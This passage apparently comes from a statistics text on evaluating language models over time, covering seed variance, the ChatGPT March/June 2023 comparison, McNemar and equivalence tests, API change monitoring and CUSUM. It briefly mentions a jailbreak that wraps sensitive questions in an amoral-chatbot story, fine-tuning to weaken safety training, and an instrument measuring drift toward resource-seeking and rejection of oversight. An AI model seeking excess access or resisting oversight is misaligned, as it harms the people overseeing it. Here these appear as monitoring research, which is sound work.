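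For smaller systems, researchers can separate more sources of variation. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) trained game-playing agents with 30 seeds per architecture and tested them repeatedly on the same maps. Its statistical model splits the variation in results into parts due to seed, map, their interaction and evaluation noise.

### What a laboratory can infer from one large training run

With a single large training run, a laboratory can draw several conclusions, all about that one model. It can estimate how good the final checkpoint is, both on the benchmark's items and on new items like them. It can also see whether that checkpoint is typical of its neighbours, find which benchmarks fluctuate most, and test whether the model improved between two points in training.

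Checkpoints from one training run, like repeated evaluations of one trained system, can't show the variance between training runs, because the checkpoints all share the same initialization, data order and early history. A laboratory that changed its data and got a better model therefore can't tell from the checkpoints alone how much of the improvement came from the data.

The laboratory can use smaller models to estimate that variance. In *ReScraper* (2026), researchers trained a 400-million-parameter model five times on each of two collections of web text. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations just below 0.004, and the worst model from the better collection scored higher than the best model from the other. Because of the cost, they repeated training only at this smallest size. Applying the same standard deviation to larger models assumes that their scores vary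 by the same amount, and larger models aren't necessarily steadier. The only two outliers among the 50 PolyPythias training runs were at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their loss.

A laboratory can also calculate how much seed variation would make its result statistically insignificant. If two recipes have one training run each and differ by two points, the gap is significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation between seeds is below about 0.7 points, even with no other noise. For Madaan and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter models, that standard deviation was 0.21 points on HellaSwag, which is low enough, but 0.80 on ARC Challenge, which is too high.

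## Two dated versions of a service: ChatGPT in March and June 2023

A laboratory can examine every checkpoint of its own training run, but its customers see only the versions it releases. In 2023 OpenAI offered March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models behind ChatGPT, and disclosed little about what had changed between them. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave both versions of each model the same questions and compared the answers. They studied the only two major versions then available, so the versions are fixed effects, while the questions and runs vary.

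### What changed between March and June

The first edition of the paper covered four tasks:

| Task | Items | Measure | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 500 | accuracy | 97.6% → 2.4% | 7.4% → 86.8% |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | share answered directly | 21% → 5% | 2% → 8% |
| Easy programming problems | 50 | code that runs and passes the tests as submitted | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% |
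| Visual puzzles | 467 | exact match | about 25% → 27.4% | about 10% → 12.2% |

The researchers also recorded the length of each response and whether the two versions gave the same final answer. Instead of this overlap, the revised edition reports the answer mismatch, the share of questions on which the two answers differ.

In the revision, which has eight tasks, Chen and colleagues added a second mathematics test, 1,506 opinion-poll questions, an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, and the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the opinion questions in March but only 22.1% in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions. Its accuracy on the medical exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%. When the researchers tried to trick GPT-4 into answering the sensitive questions by placing them in a story about an amoral chatbot, the March version answered 78% of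 them and the June version 31%.

### Changed habits or lost abilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University soon objected to how people were reading these results in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI Snake Oil. They distinguish capability, what a system can do, from behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. In their account, models get their capabilities from the expensive first stage of training, which developers don't repeat. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and can bring out or suppress those capabilities.

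Narayanan and Kapoor's main criticism was that all 500 numbers in the original prime-number test were prime, so a system that called every number prime would score 100% and one that called every number composite would score zero. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. They concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task and that only the default guess had changed.

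Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own. On this balanced test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. If its accuracy on the primes was still 97.6% in March and 2.4% in June, it got about 70% of the composites right in March and nearly all of them in June. The June version therefore called almost every number composite, and its overall accuracy was no better than guessing. But the March version did much better, which seems to contradict the critics.

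The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have such a factor. Checking only for divisibility by 2 and 3 would identify about 75% of the composites in that range. The March version may have recognized easy composites without being able to test hard ones. In one of its published answers, it wrote that 4,323 divided by 3 is 1,441 "with a remainder" (there is none) and that 4,323 is therefore prime.

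The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the June version mostly skipped it. In the first edition's test, its average response was 3.8 characters long, compared with 821 in March. The second mathematics test, which involved counting happy numbers, shows how much this mattered. A number is happy if it eventually reaches 1 when one keeps replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% when the prompt requested reasoning, but rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%, when it didn't. The June version no longer benefited much from that request, but these results don't show whether it could still have solved the problems with a different prompt.

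The programming result depended even more on the scoring rule. In June GPT-4 began to put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only, and the testing website rejected the code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, GPT-4 improved from 52% in March to 70% in June. On the Wikipedia agent task, a formatting problem lowered the March score instead. GPT-4 rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, but at least some of the March failures came from answers that the agent's software couldn't read. Scoring rules can have large effects even when the system stays the same. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) raised a model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the filter that extracted the final answers.

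Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a customer whose software stops working still has a problem, even if the model can program as well as before. The drop from 52% to 10% is a fair measure of whether GPT-4 followed the instruction to return only code, but not of how well it could program. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed this issue, construct validity, among the hard problems of evaluating language models, along with sensitivity to the prompt.

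### McNemar's test for two versions

Because both versions answer the same questions, the paired methods from the six-model comparison apply. For pass/fail items, these methods reduce to McNemar's test (1947). *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends this test for checking whether a change to a model has made the model worse.

Suppose that the March version solves 363 of 500 items and the June version 338, so accuracy averages about 70%. Between them, $b=60$ items go from right to wrong and $c=35$ from wrong to right. The other 405 items provide no information about which version is better. If the update made no difference to accuracy, each of the 95 changed items was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

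$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{25}{\sqrt{95}}\approx2.6$$

An exact binomial calculation gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.014. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version because they are looking only for deterioration.

An analyst who ignored the pairing would calculate a standard error of √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.9 points, for the five-point drop. This gives a z of only 1.7 and a p-value of about 0.08. The unpaired formula in effect assumes that the two versions disagree as often as unrelated systems with 70% accuracy would, on 42% of items. In the example they disagree on 19%. (If the items come in clusters, the standard error also needs the clustered correction described earlier.)

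The published figures are sometimes enough to apply the test. GPT-4 solved 26 of the 50 programming problems as submitted in March and five in June, so the outcome changed on at most 31 problems, and $z$ is at least 21/√31, or 3.8. The improvement after the researchers removed the extra text is less certain, because a net gain of nine problems is significant in an exact test only if the outcome changed on 17 or fewer.

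On the medical exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed, for a net loss of about four points. If every changed answer affected the score, it would take about 270 questions for a loss of that size to be significant. GPT-3.5 changed 27.9% of its answers but lost 0.8 points, and on the same assumption it would take about 17,000 questions for that loss to be significant.

### How often an unchanged version disagrees with itself

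Some of those answers would have changed without any update, because the same version can give different answers on different runs. Even at a temperature of zero, small rounding errors build up differently depending on the hardware and the other requests the server is processing. Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model at that setting and found that 1.3% of its 25,282 scores flipped between right and wrong. Using different hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%.

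The rate can be far higher with more randomness and harder tasks. In Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), an unmodified model run twice at temperature 0.7 had different outcomes on 9 of 40 difficult mathematics and programming items.

Chen and colleagues measured this baseline for the opinion questions. GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 27% of them in March and June. When the researchers ran the March version twice, it disagreed with itself on 2.8% of questions, and the June version on 7.0%. To see how to use these figures, let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities that the March and June versions give answer $k$ to a question. If the runs are independent, then

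$$P(\text{mismatch})=\frac{(1-\sum p_k^2)+(1-\sum q_k^2)}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\sum(p_k-q_k)^2$$

The first term is the rate at which two answers from the same version differ, averaged over the two versions. The second is zero if the update did not change the answer probabilities, and it grows as the two versions' probabilities diverge. For GPT-3.5 the baseline is 4.9%, so the update accounts for about 22 of the 27 percentage points.

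McNemar's test doesn't need this correction, because rerunning an unchanged version moves about as many items from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Two compressed versions of one Llama model show why the direction of changes matters as well as their number. Kübler and colleagues found that 8.7% of scores flipped in one and 9.0% in the other, but the first had almost exactly the original accuracy, while the second had lost 0.79 points, with a p-value of about 0.00002.

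Neither measure is enough by itself. McNemar's test can miss a large change in behaviour if the gains and losses cancel. Among 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, Singh found 145 with identical accuracy, but in 128 of those the two models solved different items.

### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of stability

Suppose a later update moves 50 of the 500 items from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right. McNemar's $z$ is 0.5, far from significant. But the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 2.8, so the service could have become four points worse. With only 20 items, almost any update would pass a check that looks only for a significant difference.

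To support a claim of stability, the analyst needs an equivalence test. The first step is to choose a margin $m$, the largest change that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is now that the true change is at least that large in one direction or the other. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, and the analyst concludes that the versions are equivalent only if both succeed:

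$$\frac{\hat\Delta+m}{SE}>1.645\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{m-\hat\Delta}{SE}>1.645$$

Here $\hat\Delta$ is the measured change. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% interval lies between $-m$ and $m$. In the example, that interval runs from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 2.2, so the tests show equivalence within five points but not within two.

Small margins require a lot of items. If the versions disagree on a share $p_d$ of items and their true accuracy is the same, Singh gives the required number as

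$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,p_d}{m^2}$$

With 19% disagreement and a two-point margin, the formula gives about 2,900 items. At that size, each of the two tests has an 80% chance of succeeding, which Singh describes as 80% power. But each test fails 20% of the time and the two never fail together, so both succeed only 60% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 raises the chance that both succeed to 80% and the requirement to about 4,100 items. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of items required.

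A difference can also be statistically significant and still be within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which tests language models on puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four models. The largest was 4.8 points, which is within a margin of ten. Whether ten points is a sensible margin has to be judged by what the scores are for, not by a statistical test.

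The analyst should choose the margin before seeing the data, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises, because otherwise they can always pick one that the data satisfy. People often skip this step. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had a numerical margin stated in advance.

Another option is to report the smallest margin the data support and let readers judge it, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) works out the theory of such margins.

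### An instrument for disposition drift

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) combines paired questions, self-comparison and equivalence bounds in one procedure. A disposition is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human oversight. Kaplan tested two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which answers directly.

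The main test, on self-interest, measures how often a model declines chances to gain more resources or access than its task requires. It has 30 questions, each in six paraphrases. Another 30 questions cover acceptance of oversight, and 35 harmful requests test whether the model refuses. A separate language model classifies the replies, and drift is the change, in percentage points, in the share it labels aligned.

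For the null test, Kaplan had each of 40 systems (the two models with various kinds of training and settings) answer every prompt twice. The true difference between two samples from one system is zero, even if the classifier is biased. On self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for two of the 40 systems, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero for one system on oversight and for none on harmful requests.

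A method that always reported zero would also pass a null test, so Kaplan needed positive controls, cases with a known change to detect. He fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that contained subtly harmful advice. He compared each result with the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful advice from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

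Paraphrases of a question tend to get similar replies, so Kaplan calculated the intervals by resampling whole questions. Kaplan drew 30 questions at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, kept all the replies to each, and recalculated the drift. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how much the result depends on which questions the researcher happened to write. In the main self-interest comparisons, the similarity between replies to paraphrases multiplied the variance by as much as three.

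Self-interest drift was as follows:

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

The instrument detected the positive controls, but with Qwen's reasoning on, it found no significant drift until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights already showed a 30-point drift when 75% of the answers were harmful. GPT-4's happy-number results also depended heavily on whether the model reasoned first. In both cases, testing a single setting or prompt shows only part of what changed.

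For results with no significant drift, Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. With 75% harmful answers and reasoning on, this range is ±2.9 points, or ±4.3 for a second training run. With 25% harmful answers and reasoning off, it is ±9.2 points. In this last case, the model more likely drifted by about five points than stayed stable, but 30 questions were too few to confirm it. Drift grew steadily at higher shares of harmful answers, and the same model gave harmful answers to 8% of new medical questions, compared with none after training on correct advice.

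Kaplan compares these ranges with a reference of ±5 points, but did not set that reference before the measurements. Kaplan was stricter with the earlier instrument for compressed models, choosing a margin of 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale before the run. The ±2.9 is still a useful bound, but "within ±5 points" is weaker evidence than a test with a margin set in advance.

The null test also leaves out variation between server sessions, which matters when comparing dated versions. Both samples came from the same session, but the unmodified Qwen's results differed by up to about three points between sessions on different servers. The comparisons with reasoning on were made across sessions, and an extra three points would take the ±2.9 bound beyond ±5. Anyone comparing a service in March and June should therefore repeat the self-comparison on different days, if the old version is still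 available.

### The limits of a single pair

Chen and colleagues' results for GPT-4 cover only one update, however many questions they used. A line fits any two points perfectly, so the March and June scores can't show whether there is a trend or how much scores usually change from one version to the next. Answering either question requires measurements on more dates, which continuous monitoring provides.

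Testing more tasks doesn't increase the number of updates observed, because all eight tasks compare the same two versions of GPT-4. GPT-3.5 provides a second update, but it comes from the same company and covers the same three months. Its performance also often changed in the opposite direction: GPT-3.5 got better at identifying primes and worse as a Wikipedia agent, while GPT-4 did the reverse.

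Comparing the March and June versions can't show what caused the change, since a new version may combine new training data, different fine-tuning and changes to the software that runs the model. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed instructions less faithfully in June, which describes the change more precisely but doesn't explain it. Kaplan could attribute drift to harmful advice because he trained the comparison model himself, on the same questions and with the same settings, but OpenAI's customers had no such model to compare against.

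James Zou, one of the researchers, told *Scientific American* ("Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time") that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. It is even harder to say what updates usually do, because the experimental unit is then the update. A study would need many updates, preferably from several providers, to estimate how much their effects vary.

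## Hourly monitoring of hosted models: detecting when a service has changed

Comparing two dated versions starts from a change the provider has announced. Providers can also change a service without telling anyone, and customers must then work out whether and when it changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes by sending hourly requests to 189 endpoints run by ten providers. An endpoint is an address at which a provider offers a particular model to customers' software. They collected more than 1.7 million responses over more than four months.

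### A test that needs one token

Running a benchmark every hour is expensive. DailyBench, an earlier project that tested five services four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues instead sent only the letter "x" and asked for a single token in reply.

The researchers were interested in the probabilities from which the model draws that token. Some providers return the logarithms of the 5 to 20 highest probabilities. These were available from 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

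Because of rounding errors, log probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the test compares averages. If $V$ different tokens appear in two sets of responses, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in each set, the test statistic is

$$S=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

For example, if three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in one set and −0.6, −1.0 and −3.6 in the other, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and $S$ is 0.3. When a response's list omits a token, the researchers give that token the lowest value on the list, since its true value can't be higher.

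### Accuracy and cost

To test the method on known changes, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. They fine-tuned some for 1 to 512 steps and altered others by removing weights or adding random noise. They then compared ten responses from each altered model with ten from the original. They also compared the models using two other tests. One used 100 algebra questions from MMLU, and the other, Model Equality Testing, used the text of 50-token replies to 25 prompts.

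| Test | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the statistic is higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The log-probability test was clearly more accurate than Model Equality Testing and about a thousand times cheaper. Its advantage over the algebra questions is less certain, because the intervals overlap and are based on only five original models. All three tests used the same altered models, so a paired interval for the difference in AUC would be more informative.

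The 14 cents pays for one request an hour, so collecting ten new responses takes ten hours. The AUC also averages over every threshold, including lenient ones that would often flag an unchanged model. An hourly monitor runs 8,760 tests a year on each endpoint, so it can use only very strict thresholds.

### The alarm rule and its 37 alarms

On the live endpoints, the researchers compared the latest 24 hourly samples with the 24 before them and calculated a running mean and standard deviation of $S$ over 100 values. They reported a change when $S$ was at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean and exceeded 1.0. The first condition allows for endpoints that are always noisy, and the second screens out tiny shifts on very steady ones.

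Requiring twelve standard deviations is less strict than it sounds. Consecutive values of $S$ share 47 of their 48 hours, so 100 values contain only about three non-overlapping pairs of windows. As with neighbouring checkpoints, this autocorrelation can make the noise look much smaller than it is.

The threshold of 1.0, by contrast, is demanding, because token probabilities must change by a factor of about 2.7 on average to reach it. The laboratory test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which probably moves $S$ by far less than 1.0, so the AUC of 0.915 doesn't describe the accuracy of the live rule.

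The rule also takes time to respond. If every log probability suddenly shifts by 2, the newer window fills with changed values over 24 hours, and $S$ passes 1.0 after about 12 hours. The 100 reference values should come from before $S$ starts to rise. If they included the latest hours, the rising values would inflate their standard deviation, and $S$ would be only about five standard deviations above the mean when it passed 1.0. A decline spread over two months could go undetected, because adjacent days would barely differ. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) recommends a fixed reference period when normal behaviour is stable and a moving one when it drifts naturally. A moving reference can hide slow deterioration, so a fixed one is worth keeping as well.

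Chauvin and colleagues reported 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers. The endpoints' monitoring periods add up to 42.8 years, which gives 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Fireworks had nine in 4.1 endpoint-years, while OpenAI had none in 6.9. Even if changes occur independently, OpenAI's result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models.

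Nobody knows how many of the 37 detected changes were real. The 42.8 years of monitoring contain about 375,000 hours, so a rule that raised one false alarm every 10,000 hours would produce about 37 alarms even if no service had changed. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

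Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) later provided some outside confirmation in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They used prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely reply, so that a small change to the model can break the tie. This method doesn't need log probabilities. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which showed that requests for one Mistral model now went to a larger one. Eight changes in 3.3 endpoint-years is a rate of 2.4 per endpoint per year, but the endpoints and alarm rule differed from those in the earlier study, so this isn't evidence that changes have become more frequent.

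### Repeated tests on an unchanged service

Suppose a customer tests a service every day at the 5% level, with new data each time, and the service never changes. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 100 days is

$$1-0.95^{100}\approx0.994$$

and the customer should expect about five. Testing each day at the 0.05% level would reduce the probability to about 5%, but only for those 100 days. With any fixed level, a customer who continues indefinitely will eventually get a false alarm.

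If the customer retests every day on all the data so far, the tests are correlated, so false alarms accumulate more slowly than with independent tests. But the probability of a false alarm still approaches 100% if the customer keeps testing until a result is significant.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes monitoring in terms of an alarm time:

$$\tau=\inf\{t\geq1:W_t(Z_1,\dots,Z_t)>b\}$$

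Here $Z_t$ is the score at time $t$, $W_t$ summarizes the evidence so far, and $\tau$ is the first time $W_t$ exceeds the threshold $b$. Raising $b$ makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real changes. A monitoring method therefore has to account for every time it could have raised an alarm.

### The CUSUM recursion

The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, which Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations until together they are large enough for an alarm. To detect a fall in accuracy, the analyst first expresses each score $x_t$ as a shortfall from the normal level $\mu_0$, in standard deviations, and then updates a running total:

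$$z_t=\frac{\mu_0-x_t}{\sigma},\qquad C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+z_t-k)$$

The total starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds $h$. The allowance $k$ makes the total drift downwards while nothing is wrong, and is usually set to half the shift that the analyst wants to detect. The lower limit of zero stops the total from falling so far during a long good period that it would hide a later decline.

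Suppose accuracy normally averages 80% with a daily standard deviation of two points, and let $k=0.5$ and $h=4$. The true accuracy falls by two points after day 5:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 81 | 79 | 77 | 81 | 80 | 77 | 79 | 77 | 78 | 77 | 79 | 77 |
| $z_t$ | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
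| $C_t$ | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

On day 3, the poor score raises the total to 1.0, and the good score on day 4 returns it to zero. From day 6 the shortfalls accumulate, and the alarm sounds on day 12. No day's score is more than 1.5 standard deviations below normal, so testing each day separately would not have raised an alarm.

### Average run length and detection delay

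The average run length is the expected number of samples before an alarm, and SAS, in its documentation for statistical software, describes choosing $h$ and $k$ to make it long when nothing has changed and short when something has. For independent, normally distributed scores, a standard approximation is

$$\mathrm{ARL}\approx\frac{e^{-2\Delta b}+2\Delta b-1}{2\Delta^2},\qquad b=h+1.166$$

where $\Delta$ is the true shift in standard deviations minus $k$. When $\Delta$ is zero, the formula becomes $b^2$. With $k=0.5$ and daily scores, it gives:

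| True change | $h=4$ | $h=5$ | $h=9.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 338 days | 938 days | about 70,000 days |
| Fall of 1 point (0.5 SD) | 27 days | 38 days | 110 days |
| Fall of 2 points (1 SD) | 8 days | 10 days | 19 days |

In the bottom two rows, the average run length is also the average detection delay if the total was at zero when the change happened. A rule based on each day's score alone, with a threshold that also gives one false alarm every 338 days, would take an average of 25 days to detect the two-point fall. Both methods would take about two days to detect a six-point fall.

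An average run length of 338 days still leaves about a 26% chance of a false alarm in the first 100 days. Someone monitoring 189 endpoints with $h=4$ would get a false alarm roughly every other day. With the threshold in the right-hand column, false alarms fall to about one a year across all the endpoints, but a two-point fall takes 19 days to detect instead of eight.

A method's detection delay depends on its threshold, so any comparison of delays has to hold the false-alarm rate constant. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) does this for detectors of the point at which a model starts to hallucinate. Replacing a threshold on the latest score with a CUSUM shortened the average delay by 4.5 tokens (95% interval 1.8 to 7.1).

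These calculations also assume that the analyst knows the normal level. If the baseline comes from only 20 days of data and is one standard error too high, the average time to a false alarm falls from 338 days to about 90. Autocorrelation of 0.5 between neighbouring days also shortens this time, from most of a year to a few weeks.

Thresholds don't transfer reliably from one system to another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed monitoring rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The CUSUM rule detected only 6 of 18 conversations with deliberate drift for one model and 1 of 18 for the other. For this reason, *KAISEN* (2026), which monitors the fairness of clinical risk models, recommends no default threshold. It advises users to choose a target run length in advance and calibrate the threshold on the population where they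 will use the model.

### Tests valid at any stopping time

A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm even if the system never changes. Before accusing a provider of altering a certified model, a regulator may want a stronger guarantee, such as a probability below 5% of ever raising a false alarm. Anytime-valid tests provide this guarantee.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a method based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the system has changed, at odds that would be fair if it hadn't. If $W_t$ is the gambler's wealth after $t$ rounds and there has been no change, Ville's inequality states that

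$$P\left(\sup_t W_t\geq\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\leq\alpha$$

For $\alpha=0.05$, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20. The regulator can therefore check after every result and raise the alarm as soon as wealth reaches 20.

The changed items in McNemar's test provide a simple example. If an update made no difference to accuracy, they behave like coin tosses. For each changed item, the gambler bets 40% of current wealth that it went from right to wrong. Wealth is multiplied by 1.4 if it did and by 0.6 if it went from wrong to right. These factors average 1, so the bet is fair when the update made no difference. After 22 items have gone from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, wealth is $1.4^{22}\times0.6^{8}$, or about 27.5, and the test raises an alarm.

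Richter and colleagues train a small neural network on earlier results to choose the bets. To test the method, they fine-tuned three open models to weaken their safety training, producing ten altered versions of each, and scored the toxicity of the replies. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the versions closest to the originals almost 80% of the time. On unchanged models, fewer than 5% of tests raised a false alarm. The method can also ignore changes smaller than a chosen tolerance, much as an equivalence test uses a margin.

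The lifetime guarantee makes late changes harder to detect. A gambler who keeps betting 40% of current wealth on an unchanged system has less than a ten-millionth of the original wealth after 100 losses and 100 gains. If 70% of changed items are losses from then on, the gambler needs about 250 more changed items to reach 20 times the original wealth, compared with about 36 for a gambler starting afresh. A network that learns to bet less while the system is unchanged would lose less.

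Resetting the gambler's wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1 removes the problem. This is a CUSUM on the logarithm of wealth, with a reset at zero. It detects late changes faster but gives up the lifetime guarantee. It is usually preferable for monitoring a service indefinitely, while the original test is better for checking a specific accusation.

### One endpoint, many servers

All these methods treat the scores as measurements of one system, but an endpoint may send requests to many servers, whose hardware and settings can differ. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes problems on some of the company's servers. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs.

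On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, about 0.8% at first, to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made the problem worse, and the share of misrouted requests peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. Two other faults, introduced on August 25 and 26, affected how the models chose tokens. One of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

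If a share $w$ of requests reaches faulty servers, the endpoint's output has the distribution

$$P=(1-w)P_{\text{normal}}+wP_{\text{faulty}}$$

and its average accuracy falls by only $w$ times the damage on those servers. Suppose normal servers answer 80% of test questions correctly and faulty ones 60%. With 0.8% of requests affected, average accuracy falls by 0.16 points. Detecting this by comparing the periods before and after the fault would take almost a million independent requests in each period, for 80% power. With 16% affected, the fall is 3.2 points and about 2,450 requests per period are enough.

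But requests in the same session aren't independent. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. If every session stayed on one server, the intraclass correlation in this example would be about 0.03, and sending 100 requests per session would multiply the variance of the average by about four. A tester should therefore open many short sessions instead of a few long ones.

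A monitor that takes one sample an hour is poorly suited to detecting such a fault. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, there is an 82% chance that none of the day's 24 requests reaches a faulty server. If it affects 16%, about four do, and averaging them with the other 20 hides most of the difference. Plotting the individual values would help, because a partial fault can create a second cluster even when the average barely moves.

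Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and promised to develop more sensitive ones and run them continuously on the servers customers use.

### Changed outputs and worse performance

A monitor can also detect harmless changes. In one of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, the displayed tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converted tokens to text. Their statistic gives every token equal weight, so a shift in a very unlikely token, which users would rarely notice, counts as much as a shift in the most likely one.

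Performance can also get worse without much change in the first token, for instance if a provider makes answers shorter at busy times. It may get worse on only some tasks. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one provider's copy of Llama 3.3 70B was close to normal on knowledge questions but failed badly on multi-step reasoning. A cheap hourly check is therefore best used to trigger a fuller evaluation on the tasks that matter to the customer, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest.

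### Daily and weekly cycles

If a service were slower or less accurate at busy times, scores would follow a cycle, and a customer who tested it on Monday morning and Saturday night could mistake the difference for a permanent change. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, asked a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for about three months. They found six significant peaks in a frequency analysis and attributed about 20% of the variance in the three-hourly averages to daily and weekly cycles.

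The evidence for these cycles is weak. Each of about 88 frequencies was tested separately at the 5% level, so chance alone would produce an average of 4.4 significant results. If the frequencies were independent, six or more significant results would occur by chance about 28% of the time.

The total variance is also hard to reconcile with large cycles. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent answers from an unchanging model would have a variance of $0.26^2/10$, or 0.0068. The published results imply a variance of about 0.0069. If cycles had contributed a fifth of the variance, it would have been about 0.0082. Random differences between answers from an unchanging model would therefore explain nearly all the variation.

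Chauvin and colleagues monitored the same version of GPT-4o over a period that included those three months and found no change, but their 24-hour windows would average out a daily cycle. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading measurements evenly over at least a full week. This takes little effort and protects against any cycles GPT-4o may have.

### When the date of a change is known

Sometimes a changelog or announcement gives the date of a change, and the remaining task is to estimate its effect. Interrupted time-series regression fits one line to the scores before that date and another to the scores after it:

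$$y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1t+\beta_2D_t+\beta_3(t-t_0)D_t+u_t$$

Here $t_0$ is the date of the change, and $D_t$ is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the immediate jump, and $\beta_3$ is the change in slope. This regression separates an existing trend from the effect of the change, which a comparison of two averages does not.

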